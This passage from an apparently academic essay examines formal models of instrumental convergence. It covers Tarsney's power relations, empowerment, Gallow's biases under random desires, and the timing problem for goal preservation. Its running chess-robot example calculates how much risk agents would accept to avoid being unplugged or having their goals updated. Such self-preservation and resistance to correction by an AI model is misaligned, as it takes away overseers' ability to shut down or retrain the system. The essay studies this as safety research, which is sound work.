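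Relabelling also introduces a problem that Thorstad raised about the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad imagined replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around freely but never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that going to Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going anywhere else. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same. But then we can no longer infer much from the number of states about what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

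The permuted relations have the same weakness, because they depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Inclusion and interiority are safer, because they compare exactly the same lotteries. Tarsney used these two relations to derive items on the lists.

### Survival

A destroyed agent can't do anything, so its option set contains only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. Tarsney supposed that a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives the agent at least as much power as death in the sense of inclusion. If the lottery is inside the survivor's option set and not on its edge, survival also gives the agent more power in the sense of interiority, and every agent with a goal prefers to survive.

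For example, suppose the chess robot is in the middle of a team match. If the technician unplugs it, a substitute will take over, and the match is equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. If the robot stays on, it can shift 0.1 of probability from any result to any other. The robot values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, so its expected utility if unplugged is

(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.5.

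If it stays on, it will shift 0.1 from losing to winning, which raises its expected utility to 0.6.

The robot would also take a risk to stay on. Suppose its only way of avoiding the technician has a probability p of causing a certain loss. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 0.6 is at least 0.5, so the robot would accept a risk of up to 1/6.

The largest risk the robot would accept depends on its goals. It ranges from about 13%, if the robot values a draw almost as much as a win, to about 23%, if it values a draw almost as little as a loss. The same range applies to robots that rank the three results differently, as long as the risk is of the result they like least. Every robot with a goal would therefore accept about a 13% chance of its worst outcome in order to survive.

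Tarsney proved the general version of this. Every agent with a goal will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that is better in the sense of interiority, whereas only some agents will do so for one that is better merely in the sense of inclusion. For example, if staying on had only let the robot turn draws into wins, a robot that preferred draws would have gained nothing and accepted no risk to stay on.

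The derivation relies on the idealisation that an agent that survives can, by doing nothing, get the same lottery over outcomes that its death would have produced. In the team match, this holds only if the robot can hand its board over to the substitute. If the rules allow a substitute only when a player has broken down, a robot that does nothing will lose on time, and its options may no longer include the lottery that being unplugged would have produced. People face a similar problem with life insurance, which pays their families only if they die.

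Describing outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. If each outcome records whether the robot still exists, a robot that survives can't reproduce the outcome that its death would have led to. The model can therefore represent agents that care about almost anything, but the derivation of survival works best for agents that don't care whether they are idle or dead.

### Information

Suppose the chess robot's next opponent is equally likely to be an attacker or a defender. The sharp opening wins 90% of games against defenders but only 20% against attackers, while a quiet opening wins 50% against either. If the robot can't tell which it will face, its best choice is the sharp opening, which wins 55% of the time. If it can look the opponent up first, it can play the sharp opening against defenders and the quiet one against attackers, and win 70% of the time.

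Looking the opponent up gives the robot more strategies to choose from:

| Strategy after looking up the opponent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Always play the sharp opening | 55% |
| Always play the quiet opening | 50% |
| Sharp against defenders, quiet against attackers | 70% |
| Quiet against defenders, sharp against attackers | 35% |

The first two strategies ignore the information, so the robot could have used them without it. The other two use the information, and they make both higher and lower chances of winning possible. A robot that wanted to lose would also benefit, because it could reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 35%.

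Free information therefore never removes a lottery from an agent's option set, and it may add some. Tarsney noted that this is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let P(e) be the probability that an observation has the result e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen that result. Then

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e).

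The left side is the expected utility of choosing now, when the agent has to pick one action for all possible results. The right side is the expected utility of looking first and then picking the best action for each result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the proof only requires the fact that an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a racehorse who could calculate its chances from the identity of its jockey or from everything they knew. Each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who uses less. Frank Ramsey had proved much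 the same thing in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931.

The theorem assumes that making the observation doesn't change anything else. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Abbott asks Costello whether their only match is dry. Costello is sure it is because he lit it a little while ago to check, but that test used up the match. The theorem also assumes that the agent trusts its future self to learn correctly from the evidence and then make the best choice.

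The theorem can fail if other people react to what an agent has learned, as London and Mohseni note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). For example, the robot's opponent might prepare something new if they find out that it has studied their games. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, who can't assign an exact probability to each possibility. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) traces the harm that information can do to such agents to cases in which they have to act on it. If they can ignore the information, it can't reduce the value they are guaranteed.

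Tarsney also counted some cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, since a better mind can get more out of the evidence it already has. This fits awkwardly with his model, in which agents always find the best strategy and so have nothing to gain from thinking harder. But Skyrms showed that Good's theorem also applies when an agent changes its opinions just by thinking, as long as it regards the change as learning. Roughly, this means that its present probabilities equal the average of the ones it expects to have afterwards.

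This gives an agent a reason to enhance its cognition, but only if it trusts the upgrade. Skyrms described a prisoner whose captor is about to insert into his brain a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be better off without the experiment. An AI system that suspected an upgrade would damage its reasoning would be in a similar position.

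In a related theorem, London and Mohseni proved that when agents are unsure what they value, pausing to draw new distinctions has positive expected value under fairly general conditions. In one of their examples, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange and first consider cutting it in half. They then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. The result resembles an item on Omohundro's 2008 list, that AI systems will want to clarify their goals. Tarsney's model does not cover it, because agents in that model already know the utility of every outcome.

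### Resources

Money, energy and computing power are useful for many purposes. A resource that made an agent better at pursuing *any* goal would widen the agent's options in every direction. That would increase the agent's power in the sense of interiority, so every agent with a goal would want the resource. Tarsney called this connection "a bit more tenuous" than those for survival and information, because no real resource is useful for everything.

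There is also a geometrical obstacle, because a lottery can be inside another option set with room on every side only if it gives every outcome some chance of happening. If an agent can already rule an outcome out, some of its lotteries are on the edge of the triangle, and no amount of money can create room beyond the edge. The chess robot, for example, can already make a loss certain by resigning. More money might help it win or draw, but wouldn't help a robot that wants to lose.

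Most agents can rule out at least one outcome, so inclusion usually describes resources better than interiority does. Inclusion still makes acquiring resources strictly convergent, as long as the agent can discard or ignore what it doesn't need. Some resources don't meet even this condition. For example, a large pile of cash can attract thieves even if its owner never spends any.

An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to acquiring power. Tarsney thought that allowing for such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, because an agent could be arbitrarily averse to any particular kind of action. Weak and strict convergence might still hold, he suggested, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and the two might cancel out.

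### How many items this covers

Tarsney's two propositions therefore support the drives for survival, information and resources, with information covering part of cognitive enhancement. Keeping options open is close to what he meant by power. Technology could be treated like resources, since a better tool that its owner doesn't have to use adds options without removing any.

These results don't establish the suggestion in Tarsney's footnote that every plausible convergent goal is a form of power or contributes to it. The removal of rivals, for example, doesn't follow from them. Tarsney imagined a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each of them can bring about any order they like, so everyone has as much power as possible without taking it from anyone else. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give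 way. Tarsney left open when agents would have a reason to disempower each other.

Goal preservation is outside the model from the start. Tarsney assumed, as is standard, that agents are certain their utilities will never change.

### Empowerment, a rival measure

Other researchers had already proposed a single measure of options. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued in *Empowerment* that a bacterium looking for sugar, a chimpanzee seeking status and a person saving money all gain more options. The bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, the chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and the person can do more things. The researchers also mentioned the board game Othello, in which strategy improved greatly once players understood the value of having many possible moves.

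Simply counting an agent's possible actions would be misleading, since different actions often have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues instead used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treated an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that can get through:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

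Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits of information that the sensor reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A. An agent whose actions don't affect what it senses has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably produce any of N different readings has log₂ N bits.

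Klyubin and colleagues simulated agents moving around a grid, each with a sensor whose 16 possible readings showed the rough direction of a signal. They let the agents' movements evolve to maximise empowerment. Agents that started at the signal's source reached the maximum of 4 bits, which means they had complete control over the reading. Those that started 20 squares away, with the same number of steps, reached only 2.807 bits, equivalent to choosing among seven readings.

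In the team match, if the robot can see the final result, staying on raises its empowerment from 0 bits to about 0.04, compared with 1.58 bits for a robot that could choose the result outright. The robot was willing to run a 1/6 risk of its worst outcome for that 0.04 of a bit, so a small gain in empowerment can be worth a lot to an agent with a goal.

Empowerment has the advantage that it can rank any two positions, because it gives each one a number. Tarsney's relations leave many pairs unranked. But he proved that no complete ranking can be a convergent goal for every kind of random agent, so empowerment can't always predict which position such an agent is more likely to choose.

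Empowerment covers many of the same items as Tarsney's relations. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), equates zero empowerment with death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a natural aversion to dying. It also explains why people prefer to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the same researchers tested whether empowerment could lead agents to change their surroundings. They put simulated agents whose only goal was empowerment in a Minecraft-like world of blocks. The agents dealt with hazards and rearranged the blocks to make more of the world accessible, and agents with different bodies built different structures.

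Empowerment explains the drive to seek information less well. The original measure counts only action sequences the agent could fix in advance, so it leaves out strategies such as looking up an opponent and then choosing an opening. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a 2011 version that lets the agent respond to what it observes. Even so, an agent that already has high empowerment has no particular reason to explore. Salge and colleagues therefore considered the measure a complement to theories of curiosity rather than a replacement.

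The two approaches also differ in what they try to explain. Tarsney's agents want more options because of what they can do with them, and they give options up when their goals require it. For example, a chess robot that wants to win would checkmate its opponent as soon as it could, even though this ends the game and the robot's influence over it. A robot that maximised empowerment would have a reason to keep playing.

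Empowerment is therefore closer to a drive in the psychologists' sense, and it resembles White's proposal that animals are motivated to have an effect on their surroundings. If a system had such a motive, that one motive would cause several of the behaviours on the lists. But it would not explain why the system protected its final goals, because a system can maximise empowerment without having any other goals.

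## The case for several principles: goal preservation and Gallow's three biases

Most of the lists include goal preservation, yet changing the chess robot's goal seems to leave it with as many options as before. If having more options explains why survival and resources are on the lists but not why goal preservation is, the lists need at least two principles. Gallow reached a similar view by asking what a rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires.

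### Drawing desires at random

Gallow starts with all the ways the world could turn out, called "worlds" for short. An agent's desires give each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent. If intelligence tells us nothing about final goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, we can treat these numbers as random. Gallow draws them under three conditions:

- Every world has the same average score, μ.
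- A world is as likely to score a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- The score of one world tells us nothing about the score of any other.

Tarsney's random agent doesn't have to meet the third condition, which turns out to matter a great deal.

Gallow then considers a decision with n possible acts and asks whether the agent will pick a particular act with a probability above 1/n. This is a low bar, because an act that passes it is more likely than some alternatives but may still be unlikely.

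In most of Gallow's results, a world includes a record of what the agent did. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to gather matter, and a model that scored only the final number of digits would exclude that dislike by assumption.

When there are only two acts, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, however different their consequences are. For every set of desires, there is an equally probable mirror image that scores each world as far below μ as the original scores it above. If an agent prefers act A to act B, its mirror image prefers B to A.

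### A bias towards leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, the odds can become uneven. Suppose the chess robot can enter one of three tournaments and has random desires about whom it plays. In the first tournament, it knows its opponent. In the second, the organisers toss a coin to choose between two other players, and in the third they draw lots among four more.

The robot scores each tournament by averaging its scores for the possible opponents. It might give one player a very high score, but it is unlikely to score all four players in the third tournament that highly. Averages over several opponents therefore tend to be moderate, and the tournament with a known opponent is the most likely to score highest. That tournament is also the most likely to score lowest, but this doesn't matter because the robot picks the one with the highest score.

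Gallow measured how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to world W. The measure is 1 if the act has a certain result, and it falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to ‖P_A‖.

| Tournament | Possible opponents | ‖P_A‖ | Chance that the robot picks it |
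|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Second | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Third | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow's own illustration has three unnamed acts with the same percentages. The bias can't become very large with only three acts. Gallow proved that if worlds record the agent's act, each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, each has a probability of at least 25%, so none can exceed 50%.

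None of the lists included a preference for predictable results. Gallow compared it to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked for a number between one and one billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

### A bias towards keeping one's desires

The second bias supports one of Bostrom's items. In Gallow's example, an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*. It can keep its current desires or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*.

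For the chess robot, *a* might be a day of checkers and *b* a day of chess, and a programmer might offer an update that would make it choose checkers. Suppose first that the robot cares only about which game it plays. The update is bad if the robot prefers chess and makes no difference if it prefers checkers, so the robot has no reason to accept it in either case. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, it refuses the update 75% of the time.

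Suppose the robot may also care about whether it has been updated. It compares three worlds: chess without the update, checkers without it, and checkers with it. It accepts the update only if the third is best. If each world is equally likely to be best, the robot refuses two times out of three.

Gallow concluded only that the probability of refusing was greater than one half in this decision. The mechanism seemed general enough to apply to many other decisions, but Gallow did not prove that it did.

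### A bias towards having more choices later

In Gallow's "Take or Wait", an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends once it takes one. With ten prizes and random desires, the agent takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it has a 90% chance of waiting. This is the same calculation as for the robot in the hallway, with days in place of rooms.

The bias holds for two kinds of agent, for different reasons. A *resolute* agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first step on that basis, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

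Sophisticated and resolute agents can behave very differently. In another example, an agent wants only paperclips, and a predictor who is never wrong has already given it 100 if it will hand one back today, and nothing otherwise. The agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. A sophisticated agent foresees that if it hears the prediction, it will have nothing to gain by handing one back, so it won't, and the predictor will have given it nothing. If it doesn't hear the prediction, it will hand one back, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. (Gallow assumes here that the agent chooses whatever it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.) It therefore pays the 90 and finishes with 9. A resolute agent hears the prediction, hands back a paperclip as planned and finishes with 99. The sophisticated agent has paid to avoid free information. Good's theorem rules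 this out only when nobody is predicting the agent's choices.

### Why most of Bostrom's items are missing

Gallow found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. One reason is that, by the result about pairs of acts, any complete plan that involves gathering resources is as likely to be worse than a given alternative as to be better. One of the three biases could still favour these items, but Gallow doubted that this happens reliably.

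The first bias may even count against them. An agent can't easily predict what it will decide after its mind improves, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance. New technology also has unpredictable results. If an agent is very disruptive, the future may be less predictable with it than without it.

The third bias favours options that lead to further choices, and an agent can sometimes get those choices by risking its life. Gallow imagined an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Every plan except taking the safe option immediately begins with roulette. Even if the game allows at most two rounds, a resolute agent with normally distributed random desires starts by playing roulette about 64% of the time.

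This result seems absurd because we assume that the agent wants to live, but Gallow's agent is as likely to favor a world in which it is dead as any other world. The example also depends on the safe option leaving the survivor with nothing to decide. Tarsney's derivation of survival wouldn't apply here, because it requires a survivor to have options that a dead agent lacks. Gallow and Tarsney therefore agree that an agent may want survival for the choices it brings, though they disagree about how often we can count on survival to bring them.

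Gallow also considered the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks wouldn't matter. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it small already assumes something about the agent's desires. An hour spent building a power station might be a major drawback for the agent that hates any interruption to its work on pi.

The case for removing rivals is similarly uncertain. A world without humans might be easier to predict, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. A future without them might also contain fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

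### Whether the models contain the right acts

Critics replied that nothing in Gallow's models resembles cognitive enhancement, technology or resource acquisition. All three are supposed to put an agent in a better position to do whatever it wants later, and an act with a fixed set of consequences can't represent that.

One critic imagined an agent that can make a million changes to the world. In one plan, every change is small. In another, the agent spends its first turn improving its technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But almost every agent's best plan might still begin with improving technology, and the convergence thesis is a prediction about that first step. Similarly, every ticket in a raffle has the same chance of winning, but someone who holds 900 of the 1,000 tickets will probably win.

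Whether the chess robot would accept a faster computer depends partly on whether it can decide how to use it. Suppose the game can only be won or lost, and the robot currently has a 50% chance of winning. If the computer will raise that chance to 90% whatever the robot wants, half of all robots with random desires will accept it, and the half that want to lose will refuse. If the robot can instead decide how to use the computer, and can either win or lose with 90% probability, every robot that cares about the result will accept. If the robot also has random desires about owning the computer, it accepts about 66% of the time.

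Gallow's third bias favours first steps that lead to many different plans, so it covers some cases of this kind. But in the critic's example, the agent can have equally many choices with and without the technology, so that only the size of the effects differs. Gallow replied that technology also makes results less predictable, and was unsure which consideration would outweigh the other.

The answer depends partly on the condition that the scores of different futures are independent. Under this condition, a robot could give a high score to winning at noon and a low score to winning five minutes later. A thousand nearly identical futures then give the agent a thousand separate chances of finding one it likes, while a very different future adds only one. If similar futures have similar scores, as they do for any agent with a recognisable goal, being able to reach very different futures is worth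 much more, and technology and resources are common ways of reaching them.

So Gallow's results count against the claim that agents with random desires favour resources in every decision, but much less against the claim that agents with recognisable goals favour resources with many uses.

### Goal preservation as a loss of options

Gallow attributed the second and third biases to the same mechanism, at least for sophisticated agents. In the checkers example, the robot that keeps its desires can end up playing either game, while the updated robot can end up playing only one. Goal preservation may therefore be a case of keeping options open.

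Tarsney's model can't represent this without a small addition, because its agents are certain that their utilities won't change. The argument that follows is new, and neither Tarsney nor Gallow makes it.

Suppose a successor with other goals will take over the agent's hardware and make every later choice. Even if the present agent can predict those choices, it won't be making them, so we can represent every later choice point in its decision tree as a chance event. Its option set then shrinks to a single lottery, as it does when the agent dies.

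The agent could get that lottery without changing its goals, because it starts from the same position with the same hardware and could do whatever the successor would do. If it doesn't know what goal the successor will have, it can imitate the uncertainty by choosing at random. Keeping its goals therefore gives it at least as much power in the sense of inclusion, and more if it has any real choice left.

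For example, the robot that values a win at 1, a draw at 1/2 and a loss at 0 might have to choose between the sharp opening, the cautious opening and resignation. The last column of this table shows each result's score under the robot's original goal.

| Goal after the update | What the robot does | Win | Draw | Loss | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning (no change) | Sharp opening | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | **2/3** |
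| Drawing | Cautious opening | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Losing | Resigns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One of these three at random | One of the three | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/9 | 5/12 |

The robot would accept up to a 1/8 risk of certain defeat to avoid the update that makes it want draws, and up to a 3/8 risk to avoid the random update.

Predictable and unpredictable updates also differ in which robots would want to avoid them. A robot that already wants draws loses nothing from an update that it knows will make it want draws. A random update, however, leads to a lottery in the interior of the robot's option set, meaning that the set extends beyond the lottery in every direction. By Tarsney's result about interiority, every robot with a goal would therefore prefer to avoid the random update.

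This derivation needs less idealisation than the one for survival, because imitating a successor is easier than imitating one's own absence. The result also fits Bostrom's view that goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

The argument also predicts some exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing it will make the agent want to push the right one instead. The agent can't push the left button without changing its goal, so the successor's lottery is outside the set of lotteries available without the change. The same is true of Bostrom's agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal. An agent that could bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, could make all its later choices before an update and lose nothing.

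But to explain goal preservation, the reduction must also assume that the agent judges the future by its present goals, even a future in which it will have other goals. The reduction needs this premise because the machine itself keeps all its options after the update, and options are lost only if we count them as belonging to the agent with its present goals.

### What proofs about self-modification assume

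Some researchers have derived goal preservation from this premise without mentioning options. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates possible changes to itself by its current utility function and makes only those that strictly increase its score.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. The first doesn't know that it can modify itself, so it may do so by accident and perform badly. The second, called hedonistic, aims for high utility at every moment as measured by the utility function it has at that moment, so it has an incentive to change that function. The third is the only kind that reliably keeps its goals, because it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

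Let V₀ be the agent's present utility function, Vₜ the one it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The last two kinds of agent then maximise different sums:

- Judging by present goals: E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]
- Judging by the goals of the moment: E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

Suppose the chess robot expects to win six of its next ten games, and an update would make it value sitting still instead of winning. If the robot judges the outcomes by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 6 and accepting the update scores 0. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, accepting the update scores 10.

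Everitt and colleagues warned that hedonistic agents may end up caring only about survival and not about their original goals. Such an agent would resist being shut down, since it has to keep running to enjoy its easy new goal, but it wouldn't protect the goal its designers gave it. It would therefore have self-preservation without goal preservation, though the two usually appear together on the lists. A single principle about options can't explain why some agents protect their original goals and hedonistic agents don't, because both kinds may have exactly the same options.

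### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denied that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguished means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends. They argued that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

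One case in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she hadn't failed at her goal before she abandoned it, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. She therefore seems not to have been irrational at any time.

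A commenter objected that Ronya could count her failures in advance. If she keeps the goal, she will eat the cake and fail zero times, but if she drops it, she will fail once. Southan replied that she would fail zero times in either case, because turning down the cake would only fail a goal she no longer had.

Another critic described Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

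Southan and colleagues had anticipated this "delay objection". They agreed that depriving oneself of the means to a goal is normally irrational, as it would be for Marian to throw away her paint. But they made an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has that goal by the time the failure happens. The critic answered that an agent is means-irrational when it does not take the necessary means, whether or not a failure follows.

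The paint case supports the critic. If Marian throws away her paint on the first day, she is already irrational, before she has failed at anything. Southan and colleagues could reply that her mistake is to bring about a conflict with a goal she will still have on the second day. The disagreement is therefore about whether instrumental rationality is for getting what one wants now or for never acting against the goals one has at the time. Expected utility theory, as used in the proofs about self-modification, assumes the first view. On the first day, Marian ranks a blue wall above an unpainted one, and leaving the button alone guarantees an unpainted one.

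The timing problem therefore challenges the premise that those proofs share with the argument about lost options, though it doesn't refute the proofs themselves. An agent could be very good at finding means to its current ends without caring what happens to those ends after it has given them up.

Other commenters suspected that the argument fits only short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that looks only one step ahead will be indifferent between them, but an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make will keep its goal. Southan answered that the paper didn't depend on short-sightedness. Its claim was that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and it made no prediction about what agents will do.

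Another reply was that a goal without any desire to see it achieved is hardly a goal. One commenter gave the example of Gandhi's opposition to murder, a goal an agent would want to protect. An agent that cares in this way has a reason to avoid becoming a murderer. Southan thought final goals don't have to involve this kind of caring, especially in a system without feelings.

In the same discussion, Southan conceded that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, though never required, and that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals. This matters because Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and agents may commonly keep their goals even if reason doesn't require it. But if this tendency depends on caring about a goal as Gandhi did, how common it is among AI systems depends on what kinds of goals they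 acquire.

### The items and the formal results

The table sorts the main items by the results of formal work on them. An entry under "with idealisation" depends on a simplification that real choices rarely satisfy, such as the assumption that an agent can reproduce the effects of its own death by surviving and staying idle. "Not expressible" means that the model cannot represent the item without an added rule. "Denied" means that Gallow found no general bias towards the item, or that Southan and colleagues found no requirement to pursue it, though neither claims that agents never pursue it.

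| Item | Derived | Derived with idealisation | Not expressible | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Turner and colleagues | Tarsney | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Gallow |
| Resources | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Tarsney | – | Gallow |
| Technology | Benson-Tilsen and Soares, as a kind of resource | Tarsney, by extension from resources | – | Gallow |
| Information | – | Tarsney | – | – |
| Cognitive enhancement | – | Tarsney, in part | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues | Gallow |
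| Goal preservation | Everitt and colleagues, for agents that judge by present goals; Gallow, in a simple decision | The argument about lost options | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues; Tarsney | Southan and colleagues |
| Open options | Turner and colleagues; Tarsney; Gallow, other things being equal | – | – | – |
| Leaving less to chance (on none of the lists) | Gallow, for normally distributed desires | – | – | – |

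## Whether power explains the list or only renames it

If survival, information and resources are all forms of power, power may be the principle behind much of the list. But "power" may just be another word for "useful", in which case saying that agents seek power explains no more than saying that monkeys play with puzzles because they have a "manipulation drive". Showing that power covers the items isn't enough to settle this, since White's competence motive also covered several drives without accounting for everything people do for its own sake.

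### Birthday candles

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow thought that such definitions make the claim easy to establish but uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any drawbacks, then more power can never be bad, because the definition rules out drawbacks. But birthday candles without any drawbacks are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect candles.

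Power in this sense also depends on what the agent wants. It might be knowledge of openings for a chess robot that wants to win, but skill at making bad moves for one that wants to lose. If we don't know an agent's goals, we don't know what would count as power for it, or whether gaining that power would take anything away from us.

We could instead define power as having more options, but Gallow pointed out that the claim might then be false. A longer menu takes longer to read, so a diner can reasonably prefer a short one. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment.

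Tarsney defined power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals. He admitted that his first two results, about inclusion and interiority, are fairly elementary. But he argued that they are not tautologies and that we can learn something from them about when an agent will accept a cost or a risk to gain power.

To see the difference, suppose somebody offers the chess robot a free box of candles. If the only outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss, the candles add nothing to the robot's option set, and no robot would take any risk to get them. If the outcomes also include whether the hall is candlelit, some robots would take a risk for the candles, but a robot that cares only about chess still wouldn't. In the team match, by contrast, staying on let the robot shift 0.1 of probability between results, and every robot with a goal would accept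 about a 13% chance of its worst result to stay on.

The model also predicts how this risk changes with the amount of control at stake. As before, if the technician unplugs the robot, the match is equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. The middle column is for a robot that values these results at 1, 1/2 and 0.

| What the robot can do if it stays on | Largest risk it will accept | Range across all robots with a goal |
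|---|---|---|
| Shift 0.05 of probability between results | 9% | 7–13% |
| Shift 0.1 | 17% | 13–23% |
| Shift 0.2 | 29% | 23–38% |
| Choose the result | 50% | 33–67% |

For example, shifting 0.2 of probability from losing to winning raises the robot's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7. To get that shift, it will therefore accept a chance of up to 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29%, that the attempt guarantees its defeat.

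Predictions like these avoid the circularity of psychology's named drives. A technician can use the rules of the match to work out how much control the robot would gain, predict from that how much risk it will take, and then test the prediction, much as Butler did with the monkeys in the box.

But an observer can make the theory circular again by redescribing the outcomes afterwards. Suppose the robot lets the technician unplug it. A defender of the theory might say that the robot dislikes disobedience, and that "a win after disobeying" and "a win after obeying" were separate outcomes all along. Compliance then fits the theory as well as resistance would have. Holt mocked this problem with his thumb-not-twiddling instinct. The theory makes a testable prediction only if the observer decides what counts as an outcome before watching the robot.

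### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proved a limit on what power can predict. His Proposition 5 states that no complete ranking of positions can be a convergent instrumental goal. A complete ranking compares every pair of positions, as a numerical score would.

The proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards, but four make a convenient example. Suppose the chess robot is in a tournament with three other players, so it can finish first, second, third or last. It has to choose between two kinds of influence over the result:

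- With a **veto**, it can rule out any one place, and the other three are then equally likely.
- With a **boost**, it can raise the probability of any one place to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

Agents differ in how many outcomes satisfy them. A robot that wants only to avoid last place is easy to please, and one that wants only to come first is hard to please. Both value success at 1 and failure at 0.

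| Robot | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: anything but last place | **1** | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only first place | 1/3 | **1/2** |

The robot that is easy to please uses the veto to rule out last place and is then certain to be satisfied. If it used the boost to make another place likelier, it would still have at least a 1/6 chance of finishing last. The boost is better for the robot that is hard to please, because vetoing a place it doesn't want leaves only a 1/3 chance of first place.

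If almost every agent in a population is easy to please, and each of the four places is equally likely to be the one an agent dislikes, the population satisfies Tarsney's symmetry condition. Adding a few agents with every other kind of goal makes it satisfy regularity too. A random agent from this population will almost always choose the veto. If almost every agent is hard to please instead, a random agent will almost always choose the boost.

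A convergent ranking has to work for both populations. If it puts the veto higher, it fails for the agents that are hard to please, and if it puts the boost higher, it fails for those that are easy to please. A tie fails for both, because neither population is evenly split. The ranking therefore has to leave this pair unordered, so it can't be complete.

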